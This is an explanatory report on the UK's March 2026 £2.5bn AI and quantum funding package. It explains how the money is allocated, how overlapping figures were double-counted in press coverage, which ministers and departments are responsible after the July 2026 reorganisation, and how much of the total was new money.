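# The UK's £2.5bn AI and quantum package of March 2026: what it contains, how much was new and how it is allocated

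## What was announced, and how UK public money is budgeted

On 17 March 2026 HM Treasury (the UK's finance ministry) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced £2.5bn for artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology, meaning devices that use the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light. Of this, £500m is for a Sovereign AI Fund, which offers British AI companies money, computing power and other support. Quantum technology gets up to £2bn, as much as half of which is for buying large quantum computers after 2030. Both ministers who made the announcement left the government in July 2026, and the new Prime Minister abolished the science department, so anyone tracing the money now has to look under different names.

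### The announcement of 17 March 2026

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), and Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, presented the funding at the National Quantum Computing Centre. The centre is a public laboratory at Harwell in Oxfordshire that builds, hosts and tests quantum computers. On the same day, Reeves gave the Mais lecture, an economics lecture at Bayes Business School in London, and named three "big choices" for growth: AI and innovation, regional growth, and closer ties with the European Union.

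Four texts from that day describe the package, and the differences between them affect how it adds up. Only *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* (HM Treasury, 2026) gives the £2.5bn total, which it calls a record. It lists £500m for the Sovereign AI Fund, "a record £2 billion" for quantum, and much smaller sums for research and skills. The fund was to launch in April at the self-driving car company Wayve.

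The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026), in *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, covered only quantum and gave the amount more cautiously, as "up to £2 billion". Kendall (2026) was also more cautious about the amount in a written statement, a short notice that a minister uses to inform Parliament of a decision without a debate. Kendall told Parliament that the money would fund research grants, procurement contracts, skills and infrastructure, and would cover sensing and networking as well as computing.

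The published text of *Mais Lecture 2026* (Reeves, 2026) mentions the £500m and the purchase of up to £1bn of quantum computers, but gives no combined total for AI and quantum. The "£2.5 billion" in the text refers to East-West Rail, the railway between Oxford and Cambridge.

Reeves and the science department also differed on how the purchase would work. Reeves spoke of a pledge to buy from the first UK companies to make quantum computers at commercial scale, which sounds like a guaranteed sale for those that succeed first. The department described a staged competition. Companies would propose prototypes under the ProQure programme, experts would assess them, and the most promising firms would then be invited to deliver larger machines. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to invest. ProQure has so far followed the department's version.

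### Quantum computing, sensing and networking

An ordinary computer stores information as bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, whose state can be a combination of 0 and 1. Describing the state of n qubits can take one number, called an amplitude, for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n 0s and 1s. The American company Infleqtion has delivered a 100-qubit machine to the National Quantum Computing Centre, and a full description of its state could take 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

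A single operation on the qubits can change all of those amplitudes together, so the official accounts are partly right that a quantum computer explores many answers at once. The Treasury said "dozens" and the science department said "thousands" on the same day, but neither number corresponds to anything in the physics. Both accounts also omit the difficulty of getting a right answer out. Measuring 100 qubits yields only one string of 100 digits, and the amplitudes determine only how likely each string is. A useful program has to change the amplitudes so that those of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers reinforce one another. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, including simulating molecules and materials and factoring very large numbers. A quantum computer offers no advantage for most everyday computing.

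Qubits are also fragile. Heat, vibration or a stray magnetic field can corrupt their state, and the usual remedy, quantum error correction, uses many physical qubits to make each reliable one. This is why the government is paying for development years before it expects to buy a large quantum computer.

Quantum sensing uses the same fragility that makes quantum states poor at storing information. Because the slightest disturbance upsets them, they are very good for taking measurements. Researchers at University College London are exploring wearable brain scanners for people with epilepsy, and a separate group is building sensors that find gas leaks or reveal what lies underground. Quantum sensing also includes clocks. Power grids, banks and telephone networks take their time signals from navigation satellites, which an attacker can jam or imitate. David Cumming, who directs a research centre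 for quantum navigation and timing led by the University of Glasgow, presented the centre's clocks as an alternative in remarks that the science department published with its release.

Quantum networking sends quantum states from one place to another, usually as single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures those particles disturbs them, so two parties can agree on an encryption key and detect whether anyone has intercepted it. Such links might later connect separate quantum computers.

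Governments have several reasons to fund all three. The fields use the same lasers, cooling equipment, specialised materials and trained physicists, so money for one tends to help the others. They will also mature at different times. Some sensors are close to being products, while a large, reliable computer is probably years away and few private customers will order one in advance. Governments also have security reasons, because a big enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects communications, and armed forces want navigation that works without satellites. The UK has had a national programme since 2014, backed by more than £1bn of public funding before March 2026. Ministers also cite large economic forecasts, which need to be tested separately.

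### From Spending Review to payment

Different bodies decide British public spending in a series of stages. Ministers can announce a sum at any stage, or at several, but an announcement does not itself move any money.

The Treasury first agrees budgets with each department for several years ahead, in a Spending Review. The 2025 review covered the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30 (the Spending Review period), but set day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29. A financial year runs from April to March, so the period ends on 31 March 2030. The quantum computers that the government hopes to buy "beyond 2030" therefore fall largely or wholly outside it, and a later Spending Review will have to fund them.

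The settlement gives each department a budget, and Parliament votes on the spending each year. The department divides its budget into sums, called allocations, for its programmes and the public bodies it sponsors. Most government research money goes next to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which makes its own allocations to the research councils and to Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds companies. At this stage the money has a purpose but no recipient, and the department or UKRI can still change the allocation.

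Funders choose recipients through a competition or an investment decision. In a competition, the funder publishes its terms, companies or universities apply, and assessors score the applications. In an investment fund, staff look for companies, examine them and negotiate a price, much as a private investor would. A contract or grant agreement then makes the commitment legally binding. The funder usually pays in instalments as the recipient reports costs or reaches agreed milestones, so payments may continue for several years after the contract is signed.

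The first quantum computing awards show that money can be announced months before it is contracted or paid. On 5 December 2026, almost nine months after the March announcement, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced £140m for eleven firms in *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026). It wrote that they "will be contracted" in the first phase of ProQure, which suggests that the winners had been chosen but the contracts were not yet in place. The December announcement gave no sign that any of the firms had been paid.

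### Day-to-day spending, capital and investments

Budgets also separate day-to-day spending, such as salaries, rent and supplies, from capital spending on things that last, such as buildings, laboratories and computers. Under the Treasury's budgeting rules, most research and development counts as capital, even when it pays researchers' wages, because the knowledge should remain useful. Much of the quantum money is therefore capital, whether it buys equipment or research.

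The state can also buy shares or make loans, which give it an asset it may later sell or collect on. The Sovereign AI Fund invests this way. In November 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) announced that the fund had joined a $70m investment round in Agon, a London company building simulated battlefields for testing military AI. The round valued the company at $450m. Unlike a grant, the stake gives taxpayers a return if Agon prospers, though they may lose all of it if Agon fails.

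The distinction affects how easily a Chancellor can afford a promise. Reeves said in her Mais lecture that her first Budget had changed the fiscal rules so that government "counts the financial benefits of investment and not just the costs". The debt measure in the new rules subtracts financial assets, such as shares and loans, from what the state owes. If the government borrows £10m to buy shares at a fair price, the measure doesn't change, but if it borrows £10m to give away as a grant, the measure rises by £10m. Buying a quantum computer has the same effect as the grant, because the measure excludes physical assets. A headline total can therefore include both share purchases and grants, even though they affect the public finances quite differently.

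### "Up to", "over" and "worth"

A promise to spend "up to" £1bn on quantum computers sets a maximum but no minimum. The government would keep that promise if it spent £300m, and strictly even if it spent nothing.

By contrast, "over" sets a floor, normally a round number a little below the planned amount. The science department built its £2bn by adding "over £1 billion" of support across four years to up to £1bn for buying computers. Adding a floor to a ceiling gives neither a minimum nor a maximum. The total could be well below £2bn if the purchases are small, or slightly above it if the four-year support comes to £1.1bn and the purchases reach their limit. "Up to £2 billion" is therefore a fair rounding but not a reliable maximum. The Treasury dropped "up to" from its £2bn and kept it only for the purchase, which made the total look more certain than its largest part.

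When a package is described as "worth" a sum, that sum may include things other than cash and usually covers several years. Computing time from the Sovereign AI Fund is one example. A company that gets free use of a government supercomputer receives something of value but no cash, and the stated value depends on how the government prices an hour of use. "A share of" gives only the total for a group. The business department used the phrase in December for the £140m, and that figure alone doesn't show how much any one of the eleven firms will get.

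### Who is responsible now

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and changed the ministers and departments responsible for the package. On 20 July the Prime Minister's Office announced that John Healey was the new Chancellor and that Reeves had left the government (*Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Kendall left the same day (Young, 2026, *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*). Jonathan Reynolds returned as Business Secretary, with science added to the job (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*).

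| Responsibility | On 17 March 2026 | Since the changes of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellor of the Exchequer | Rachel Reeves | John Healey |
| Quantum programmes | Liz Kendall, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Jonathan Reynolds, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Sovereign AI Fund | Liz Kendall, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Kanishka Narayan, AI Minister, Cabinet Office |

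The Cabinet Office published the new arrangement on 22 July in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The business department took a longer name and the lead on science and emerging industries. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety and the government's digital services went to the culture department. The Royal Society wrote in *Changes to government science department* that the Prime Minister had merged the science department into the new business department, though that does not describe what happened to AI strategy. The society's president, Paul Nurse, insisted that science must be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department.

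Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged AI policy the most fragmented area after the reorganisation and doubted how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member. The Cabinet Office's list of changes did not mention UKRI or the Sovereign AI Fund, so their place in the new structure has to be inferred from later announcements. The Cabinet Office and Narayan now issue news of the fund, while the quantum awards of 5 December came jointly from Reynolds's department, UKRI and Innovate UK. Responsibility for the package, which two ministers launched together in March, is therefore now split between the Cabinet Office and Reynolds's department.

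Less has changed below ministerial level. UKRI still delivers ProQure with the National Quantum Computing Centre and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Part of the work is to set up testbeds, which are working quantum computers that outside experts can use and measure, so that the government does not have to rely on each company's account of its own machine. UKRI also funds the five quantum research hubs, including Cumming's navigation and timing centre. The hubs are led by universities, and each covers one area of the technology.

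## Adding up the £2.5bn

The £2.5bn consists of £500m for the Sovereign AI Fund, a little over £1bn for quantum research, skills and facilities over four years, and up to £1bn for buying quantum computers after 2030. The other amounts in the March announcements are part of the quantum money. The government never set the package out this way, and some publications added overlapping amounts together and got totals more than £200m too high.

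### The Treasury's four bullets

In *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, the Treasury listed four items: £500m for the Sovereign AI Fund, £2bn for quantum, "an extra £13.8 million" for the five quantum research hubs and "a further £12 million" for a centre that will teach researchers to commercialise their work. The words "extra" and "further" suggest that all four should be added, which gives £2,525.8m. The total rounds to £2.5bn with or without the two small sums, so it is unclear from the headline figure whether the £2bn includes them.

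Other official texts include them in the quantum package. The science department listed the £13.8m among the things the quantum money would pay for. UKRI's *UK leads the world into the quantum age* names both the hubs and the skills centre as initial investments within a "wider £2 billion quantum package". Only the first two bullets should therefore go into the sum. The £13.8m is extra money for the hubs, on top of their existing grants, but it does not increase the package's total.

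### The science department's list

The department split the quantum money in two in *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*: £1bn for buying computers, and "over £1 billion over the next 4 years" for everything else. Under the four-year money it gave seven amounts:

- over £500m for quantum computing
- over £400m for sensing and navigation, and the skills and infrastructure to bring them to market
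- £125m for networking
- £205m for sensing and navigation
- £13.8m for the research hubs
- £90m for infrastructure
- £20m for skills and commercialisation

Adding them all gives:

500 + 400 + 125 + 205 + 13.8 + 90 + 20 = £1,353.8m

Adding the £1bn purchase would bring quantum funding to £2.35bn, above the "up to £2 billion" that the same department announced, and the whole package to £2.85bn, so some of the lines must include others.

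Most of the overlap is between the "over £400m" and three amounts further down the list: £205m for sensing and navigation, £20m for skills and £90m for infrastructure. The department's description of the £400m covers all three subjects, and the amounts total £315m, which fits within it. It is less clear whether the £400m also includes the £125m for networking. The description doesn't mention networking, which suggests that the £125m is separate. But the department also put networking and sensing together in a single bullet, as "dedicated funding", and sensing clearly belongs to the £400m.

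### Is networking inside the £400m?

If networking is separate, the four-year total is:

500 + 400 + 125 = £1,025m

This follows the department's words closely and matches "over £1 billion". It also leaves at least £85m of the £400m with no stated use, though the hub money may account for some of that.

If networking is inside, the numbers fit together differently. Networking, sensing and infrastructure come to £420m (125 + 205 + 90), which a press officer would naturally round to "over £400m". The total is then:

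500 + 420 + 13.8 + 20 = £953.8m

Also counting the hubs and the skills money as part of the £400m would not change this total, because it would only relabel them. The list's £954m probably falls short of "over £1 billion" for two reasons. "Over £500m" is a minimum, so computing may get much more. The department also promised "fresh support" for the Quantum Software Lab, a research group in Edinburgh, without giving an amount. UKRI lists £20m for work by the lab and the National Quantum Computing Centre to test and compare quantum computers, and the University of Edinburgh's *Quantum computing research turbocharged by funding boost* also includes £20m in the £2bn package. The department's £20m was for skills and commercialisation, so this looks like a different £20m. If it is, the list comes to about £974m.

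The nearest thing to an official check is a table in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, from December 2025. For the four years of the Spending Review period, it lists £426m for quantum technologies under government and social priorities and £588m under supporting innovative companies, a total of £1,013m after rounding.

This appears to be the same money that the department announced in March. WiredGov's *UK Government announces up to £2 billion for quantum technologies* (2026) equates the two, and the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), published in June, supports the match. The plan reported "nearly £4 billion" of UKRI funding for six technologies, including £643m for engineering biology and £718m for connectivity, semiconductors and cyber security combined, the same amounts as in UKRI's table. Adding UKRI's £1,584m for AI and £1,013m for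 quantum gives £3,958m. The plan's "over £1 billion for quantum" must therefore be the £1,013m, and the plan lists the purchase of computers separately, as "up to a further £1 billion".

UKRI's total of £1,013m suggests that networking is inside the £400m. If networking were separate, the lines would add up to at least £1,025m, which is £12m more than UKRI has set aside. If it is inside, the lines match the total if computing gets about £559m, or £539m if the Edinburgh money is a separate £20m. Both figures are consistent with "over £500m".

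The evidence isn't conclusive, because £12m is a small gap. UKRI calls its budgets a guide and warns that the amounts for individual technologies may change. It also pays for some skills and shared facilities from other parts of its budget, which could easily cover £12m.

None of the main official documents has a table that settles the question. UKRI's budget divides the quantum money by year and purpose, but not by technology. Its delivery plan for 2026-27 gives a single quantum figure for the year (UKRI, 2026). Neither Kendall's written statement to Parliament nor the June sector plan breaks down the four-year money. UKRI could resolve this by publishing a breakdown, and any MP could ask for one in a written question.

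The two totals differ by £71m, less than 3% of the package. Networking gets £125m and sensing £205m in both cases. Computing is a larger source of uncertainty because the department gave only a minimum figure for it.

### The whole package in one table

Only the rows marked "yes" in the last column count towards the total. The other rows show what the four-year quantum money pays for, and some of them overlap.

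| Line | Amount | Years covered | Body responsible | Add to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | Not stated in the March releases | Cabinet Office (science department until July 2026) | Yes |
| Purchase of large quantum computers | Up to £1,000m | Beyond 2030 | Business department, with UKRI running ProQure | Yes, as a maximum |
| Quantum research, skills and facilities | Over £1,000m (£1,013m in UKRI's budget) | 2026-27 to 2029-30 | UKRI | Yes |
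| – Quantum computing | Over £500m | Same four years | UKRI | No |
| – Sensing and navigation, with skills and infrastructure | Over £400m | Same four years | UKRI | No; contains several of the lines below |
| – Networking | £125m | Same four years | UKRI | No; probably inside the £400m |
| – Sensing and navigation | £205m | Same four years | UKRI | No; inside the £400m |
| – Infrastructure | £90m | Same four years | UKRI | No; inside the £400m |
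| – Skills and commercialisation | £20m | Same four years | UKRI for the £12m skills centre; not stated for the rest | No; the £12m is probably part of it |
| – Research hubs | £13.8m | Same four years | UKRI | No |
| – Quantum Software Lab and National Quantum Computing Centre | £20m | Not stated | UKRI | No |

The three rows marked "yes" come to £2,513m. Without the purchase, which has no minimum, they come to about £1.5bn.

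In a written statement in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), part of the official record of Parliament, Reeves described the up to £2bn as money for "the next decade". NSSIF, a government fund that invests in technology with security uses, gave the same period. Applying the department's "next 4 years" to the whole £2bn would give £500m a year, roughly double the average of about £253m a year in UKRI's budget for that period.

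Later announcements can also lead to double counting. The £140m that the business department announced for eleven firms on 5 December 2026 doesn't raise the total. It most likely comes from the "over £500m" for computing. It doesn't seem to come from the £1bn for buying computers, because the competition notice, the UK government's *Contracts for Innovation*, reserves that budget for a later procurement and rules out buying machines in the first phase. The June sector plan also lists £51.2m for a new National Cryogenics Facility, which will work on the extreme cooling that many quantum computers need. That money could be part of the £90m for infrastructure, but the plan doesn't connect the two.

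Some public money for the same technologies is outside the package. According to the sector plan, the state-owned British Business Bank put £100m into Oxford Quantum Circuits and £40m into Quantum Motion, both British makers of quantum computers. By coincidence, the two investments also total £140m, and Quantum Motion is one of the eleven firms in the December announcement, so the two sums are easy to confuse.

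The £2.5bn includes UKRI's four-year budget for quantum but not its larger four-year budget for AI, the £1,584m in the same table. Including both would bring the total to about £4.1bn, assuming that none of UKRI's AI money pays for the Sovereign AI Fund. The £2.5bn is therefore a poor measure of what the government plans to spend on AI and quantum together, and it doesn't show which gets more.

### How press reports got the total wrong

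The most common mistake was to treat the department's overlapping figures as separate shares. Quantum Computing Report, a trade news site, wrote that the four-year allocation "is divided into" £500m, £400m, £125m and £205m. Those add up to £1.23bn, even though the same article gives the total as "over £1 billion". The £400m already includes the £205m, which the department listed for sensing and navigation. The article described the £205m as money for medical diagnostics and secure communications, so readers can't tell that the two figures overlap.

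PostQuantum, a website about quantum security, used the same four amounts to divide "the remaining £1 billion", but they add up to £230m more than that. It also described the £400m as money for "supporting infrastructure and workforce development", which removes the overlap with sensing but changes what the department wrote. The department's separate lines for infrastructure and skills total only £110m, so most of the £400m would be unexplained.

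Only a little over half of the £1bn for quantum over four years goes to computing. Computer Weekly reported that the government would invest the full £1bn to win the race for "quantum computing at scale", although the article's list also includes sensing and networking.

Other reports confused the purchase with the whole quantum package. Keltie (2026), a firm of patent attorneys, opened its summary by describing ProQure as "a £2 billion procurement programme", which is about twice what the government plans to buy. Further down, it correctly wrote that around half the money would go on buying computers.

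Ministers helped to cause this confusion. Kendall's written statement announced a commitment to buying large quantum computers "backed by up to £2 billion of Government investment in quantum technologies". This is accurate, because the £2bn covers quantum technologies in general. But in the House of Commons that week, according to Westminster Brief, Kendall described a plan to buy large-scale quantum computers "backed by £2 billion of funding", which sounds like the budget for the purchase.

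Cambridge Wireless' *The government's latest commitment to quantum technologies* made a different mistake, giving the size of the quantum package as "~£2–2.5 billion". The government never offered more than £2bn for quantum. The £2.5bn figure is the Treasury's total for AI and quantum together, which includes the £500m Sovereign AI Fund.

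## How much of it was new money

Ministers and UKRI had announced about £1.5bn of the £2.5bn, or 60%, before 17 March 2026. The new part was the promise to spend up to £1bn on quantum computers, which the government intends to buy after 2030. The March package seems to have added no money for the four years that already have budgets.

"New" can mean several things in public spending, and a minister can use the word truthfully in one sense while readers take it in another. Four questions separate the meanings:

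1. Had the government announced the money before?
2. Did a published budget already include it?
3. Does it raise spending above the previous plan?
4. Does it raise total science spending, or only move money within the total?

Most of the March package came from an increase in science spending that the Treasury had already made in a Spending Review. The increase was real, but ministers announced parts of it again as each body decided how to use its share. A grant can also be newly announced without adding to planned spending. If UKRI gives a laboratory £10m from a research budget it published a year ago, the grant is news to the laboratory, but the budget already included the money, and other laboratories have £10m less to compete for.

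### The £500m for AI

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025*, published on 11 June 2025, appears to be the first official document to allocate money to the Sovereign AI Fund. The Treasury set aside £2bn for AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30, part of it to support AI companies "through the new UK Sovereign AI Unit". *UK spending review*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* both gave the unit's share as up to £500m. In its original Digital and Technologies Sector Plan, published on 23 June (the June 2026 plan cited above is the one-year update), the government promised £500m to create the unit, without the "up to".

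The sovereign AI "unit" and the later "fund" are the same scheme. The day after the March announcement, Kendall told MPs that £500m was "backing our new sovereign AI unit", according to Westminster Brief. In its June 2026 update, the UK government listed a "Sovereign AI venture fund" among the commitments it had made in the 2025 plan.

The £500m fund announced in March is part of the £2bn for AI in the 2025 Spending Review, so adding the two figures would count it twice. The March releases gave no period for the fund, but the £2bn covers four financial years, so the £500m presumably does too. The £2bn also has to pay for the AI Security Institute (£240m), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and a £1bn expansion of public computing for AI research. If all of that £1bn comes from the £2bn, about £260m remains for everything else, including university courses, fellowships and help for businesses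 adopting AI.

### The quantum money in June and December 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced £670m for quantum computing in a UK Government press release of 23 June 2025, *Tech innovators backed to set up and scale up in Britain*. The release also promised the National Quantum Computing Centre a ten-year funding settlement. Over £500m of the £670m falls in the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to *How the UK is backing quantum* (2025), a guest article on the website of the technology trade association techUK. techUK's *Ambitious quantum computing mission officially funded as part of the Industrial Strategy* gives the same figure and adds that the commitment to the centre runs to 2037. That leaves less than £170m for other years, presumably most of it for the centre.

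In March 2026 the science department listed "over £500 million" for quantum computing over the next four years. The amount, purpose and period all match those announced nine months earlier, so this was the same money. Between the two announcements, Narayan (2025) told an MP in an October written answer, *Quantum Technology*, that the government was allocating the £670m and that funding would be available from the following year.

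UKRI published the rest of the four-year quantum money, including sensing and networking, in its budget on 17 December. The Quantum Insider's *UKRI Maps £38.6 Billion R&D Budget, Commits £1 Billion to Quantum* (2025) reported the £1,013m for quantum the same day, and techUK's *UKRI announces £1 billion+ for quantum technologies in budget allocation* followed a day later. Roughly half of the £1,013m was new at that point, because the June announcement had covered only computing.

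The quantum amounts announced in March 2026 came from money that had already been allocated. In June 2025 the Treasury gave the science department £58.5bn for research over four years. In October the department allocated £38.6bn of this to UKRI (DSIT, 2025). UKRI set aside £1,013m of that for quantum in December, and in March ministers announced how much of the quantum money would go to computing, sensing and networking.

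### What the Treasury told Reuters

On 16 March, the evening before the launch, Reuters reported, citing the Treasury, that the £2bn quantum plan included £1bn of previously announced spending (Schomberg, 2026, *UK's Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*). The report also noted that the government had announced the £500m AI fund the year before. A techUK account, which WiredGov republished on the day of the launch, likewise described the four-year money as more than £1bn "as announced by UKRI in December 2025".

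The official releases were less clear than Reuters about how much of the money was new. In *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, the Treasury wrote that Reeves and Kendall had announced "the new investment" at Harwell and didn't mention that any of the money was old. In *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, the science department included the four-year £1bn among "the investments announced today". Elsewhere, techUK had traced the quantum money to December, but its *Chancellor chooses tech for growth in her second Mais lecture* called the total "a new £2.5 billion investment".

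The calculation uses UKRI's figure for the four-year quantum money:

Announced before: £500m + £1,013m = £1,513m, or 60%

New: up to £1,000m, or 40%

At most 40% of the package is new money. If the government spent only £300m on computers, the package would be smaller and about 17% of it would be new. The new money also comes last, so nearly everything that companies and researchers can expect to receive before April 2030 is part of the other 60%.

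### "Extra", "further" and "additional"

The "extra" £13.8m for the quantum research hubs and the "further" £12m for a commercialisation skills centre sound like new money in the March releases. But UKRI called both "initial UKRI investments", and none of the releases mentioned an increase in its budget, so the money most likely came from the £38.6bn UKRI already had. It could be part of the £1,013m for quantum, or it could come from UKRI's separate budget for skills and shared facilities.

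The hubs started with about £100m in 2024, according to The Quantum Insider's *UK Commits £500 Million to Quantum Computing Amid Sovereignty And Security Concerns*, so the £13.8m increases their funding by around 14%. The two awards appear to have been first announced in March, like the £10m laboratory grant in the example above, but they didn't add to UKRI's planned spending. Counting them as new money would raise the new share of the package by only one percentage point.

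techUK's December article mentions a similar amount, £14m, that the government announced in November 2025 for quantum sensing and networks. The article doesn't connect that money to the hubs, so it is probably separate.

The science department also promised "an additional £90 million" for quantum infrastructure, but did not say what it was additional to. Such money can be new to a project but come from an existing pot. For example, the UKRI Infrastructure Fund is paying for a later project, the National Cryogenics Facility, a £51.2m laboratory for extreme cooling at Daresbury in Cheshire, according to the UK government's June 2026 update.

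### Is quantum spending rising?

UKRI's budget splits the quantum money between research on government priorities and support for companies. Adding the two amounts for each year gives the annual totals, which UKRI doesn't publish in a single table.

| Financial year | Research on government priorities (£m) | Support for companies (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | 84 | 85 | 169 |
| 2027-28 | 98 | 151 | 249 |
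| 2028-29 | 126 | 171 | 297 |
| 2029-30 | 118 | 180 | 298 |
| Four years | 426 | 588 | 1,013 |

*The amounts are rounded, so some of them don't add up exactly.*

The total rises by 76% between the first year and the last, and support for companies accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. Funding averages £253m a year, but the current year, 2026-27, has only a sixth of the money, while the last two years have almost three-fifths.

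Comparing this with earlier spending is much harder. According to the government's 2025 sector plan, the national quantum programme had invested over £1.1bn since 2014, or roughly £100m a year. UKRI's planned average is about two and a half times that, but inflation accounts for some of the difference, and the eleven-year average probably understates what the government was spending by the end of the period.

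The last two years before the new budget would make a better baseline, but official figures for them are incomplete. The science department's allocations for 2025-26 (DSIT, 2025) have no line for quantum. They divide UKRI's £8.8bn mainly by research council, and quantum grants could come from several councils or from the £2.8bn for cross-council programmes. The nearest figure is a £121m pledge from April 2025, reported in City AM's *UK backs quantum with £500m*. If that were the whole quantum budget for 2025-26, the £169m for 2026-27 would be a 40% increase. But a pledge isn't a full budget, and payments on older grants may well have come on top of it.

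For 2024-25 there are only partial figures, such as the £100m for the hubs, which covers several years, and the £80m that the previous government promised in March 2023 for "key activities" over two years. They can't be added up to give a total for the year.

UKRI has reorganised its spending around outcomes and warns that "it is not possible to directly compare these allocations to previous budgets". The warning specifically covers comparisons with past investment in a sector. It is reasonable because the new quantum lines include work that UKRI carries out for the science department. Some of that money may previously have been in the department's own budget, and moving it to UKRI would raise UKRI's quantum spending without increasing the total spent on quantum.

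UKRI could still apply its new categories to the grants it paid in 2024-25 and 2025-26 and publish the result. The government has made a simpler comparison for engineering biology, which redesigns living things to make medicines, materials and food. In its June 2026 update, it reported that UKRI's £643m for the field was £263m more than promised in the 2025 sector plan, but it gave no such figure for quantum.

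Quantum spending is probably rising, but the published figures don't show by how much. The decisions behind the increase date from June and December 2025, and the March announcement didn't change the four-year total.

### The other £2.5bn

The UK had already announced £2.5bn for quantum in DSIT's *National quantum strategy*, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published on 15 March 2023 and which set out a programme from 2024 to 2034. The Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub's *UK National Quantum Strategy published* describes the £80m over two years as additional to that programme's funding.

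The £2.5bn announced in 2023 was for quantum alone, over ten years. The £2.5bn announced in 2026 includes £500m for AI and combines four-year budgets with purchases after 2030. The matching totals do not mean that quantum funding stayed the same or that ministers announced the same pledge twice.

Yearly amounts make a better comparison. The 2023 strategy's pledge equals £250m a year, and UKRI's plan averages £253m. Over the four years from 2026-27, that is £1,000m under the old pledge and £1,013m under the new budget, which is an increase of about 1% in cash but a cut after three years of inflation.

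The long-term comparison is less clear. Over the decade Reeves gave in Hansard, funding of up to £2bn comes to at most £200m a year, less than Sunak's government had promised. But Reeves's figure leaves out most of the research the government will presumably fund after March 2030. If the government spends the full £1bn on computers by 2034 and keeps paying for research, the total for 2024 to 2034 could well pass £2.5bn.

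The 2023 pledge was also a weaker commitment than UKRI's budget. An MP asked for a breakdown of the £2.5bn by year and department. A week after the strategy came out, Freeman (2023) replied for the government in *Quantum Technology* that specific allocations would be decided "in due course", through the usual spending process. Ministers had announced the money, but no published budget included it. The £1bn for quantum computers has likewise been announced but does not yet appear in a published budget.

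Keir Starmer's government doesn't seem to have adopted the pledge. The Quantum Insider, relaying a *Financial Times* report from June 2025, wrote that Labour had reviewed the technology commitments it inherited to see whether it could afford them. The article called the quantum computing funding that followed "far smaller" than the 2023 pledge. That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets four years of funding for computing against ten years for all quantum technologies.

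Labour kept the strategy's missions, five long-term goals that Sunak's government added in November 2023. One is to have quantum computers in the UK by 2035 that clearly outperform supercomputers. The quantum chapter of Labour's 2025 sector plan repeats the missions and promises "an ambitious long-term quantum programme", but it doesn't mention the £2.5bn. Andy Burnham's government inherited this position in July 2026. It is therefore safer to treat the 2023 figure as a lapsed promise than as part of the current plan. It is still a useful benchmark because £250m a year was already the official ambition three years before the March package.

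### Effects on other science budgets

In the June 2025 Spending Review, HM Treasury planned for total public spending on research to rise by 11% in cash terms, from £20.4bn in 2025-26 to £22.6bn in 2029-30. The science department's part of this rises by 9%, from £13.9bn to £15.2bn. The March 2026 package changed neither total.

UKRI gets most of its increase early. Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade* reported an above-inflation rise of 4.6% in 2026-27, to £9.2bn. Part of that rise may be an accounting change because, according to a footnote in DSIT's plan, the 2025-26 figure leaves out a few programmes that the department managed itself. Growth then slows to about 2% a year by the end of the period. The Campaign for Science and Engineering expects UKRI's budget to be broadly flat in real terms in the later years.

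UKRI's quantum budget is growing much faster than its total budget. Between 2026-27 and 2029-30, UKRI's annual budget rises by £766m. Quantum accounts for £129m of that, about a sixth, though it makes up only 2% to 3% of spending. The annual AI budget rises by £280m, so the two fields together account for more than half of the increase.

Other areas have to grow more slowly or shrink. The budget for curiosity-driven research, where scientists rather than ministers choose the subject, falls from £3,653m to £3,638m. That slightly overstates the squeeze, because UKRI is moving some university funding out of this category. But the grants that researchers apply for through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council rise only from £292m to £295m over three years, which is a cut after any normal rate of inflation.

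MPs asked Kendall about the pressure on physics funding on 18 March 2026, the day after the announcement. Westminster Brief records one MP asking about a "significant reduction in funding" at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the part of UKRI that funds particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics and runs large national laboratories. Another MP had heard from a constituent who worked there that UKRI was developing a model that would sharply reduce spending in all of the council's fields, including quantum science. The council had already warned staff of possible job losses.

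Kendall replied that the council's budget was rising slightly in cash terms and was flat after inflation. Kendall attributed the problem to about five years of overspending by the council, which UKRI had covered with money from elsewhere, "meaning other things have not been funded as a result". A flat budget can still mean cuts for the council, because it can no longer overspend.

If Kendall was right, the squeeze would have come without the quantum programme, and nothing in the exchange shows that the council's money went to quantum. The two are still connected, because UKRI has a fixed total and chose to put the growth into quantum, AI and other government priorities instead of using some of it to ease the council's problem. The council also helps to run the National Quantum Computing Centre, where Reeves and Kendall had launched the package the day before.

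### The four questions, line by line

The table takes the "previous plan" to be the one in force on 16 March 2026.
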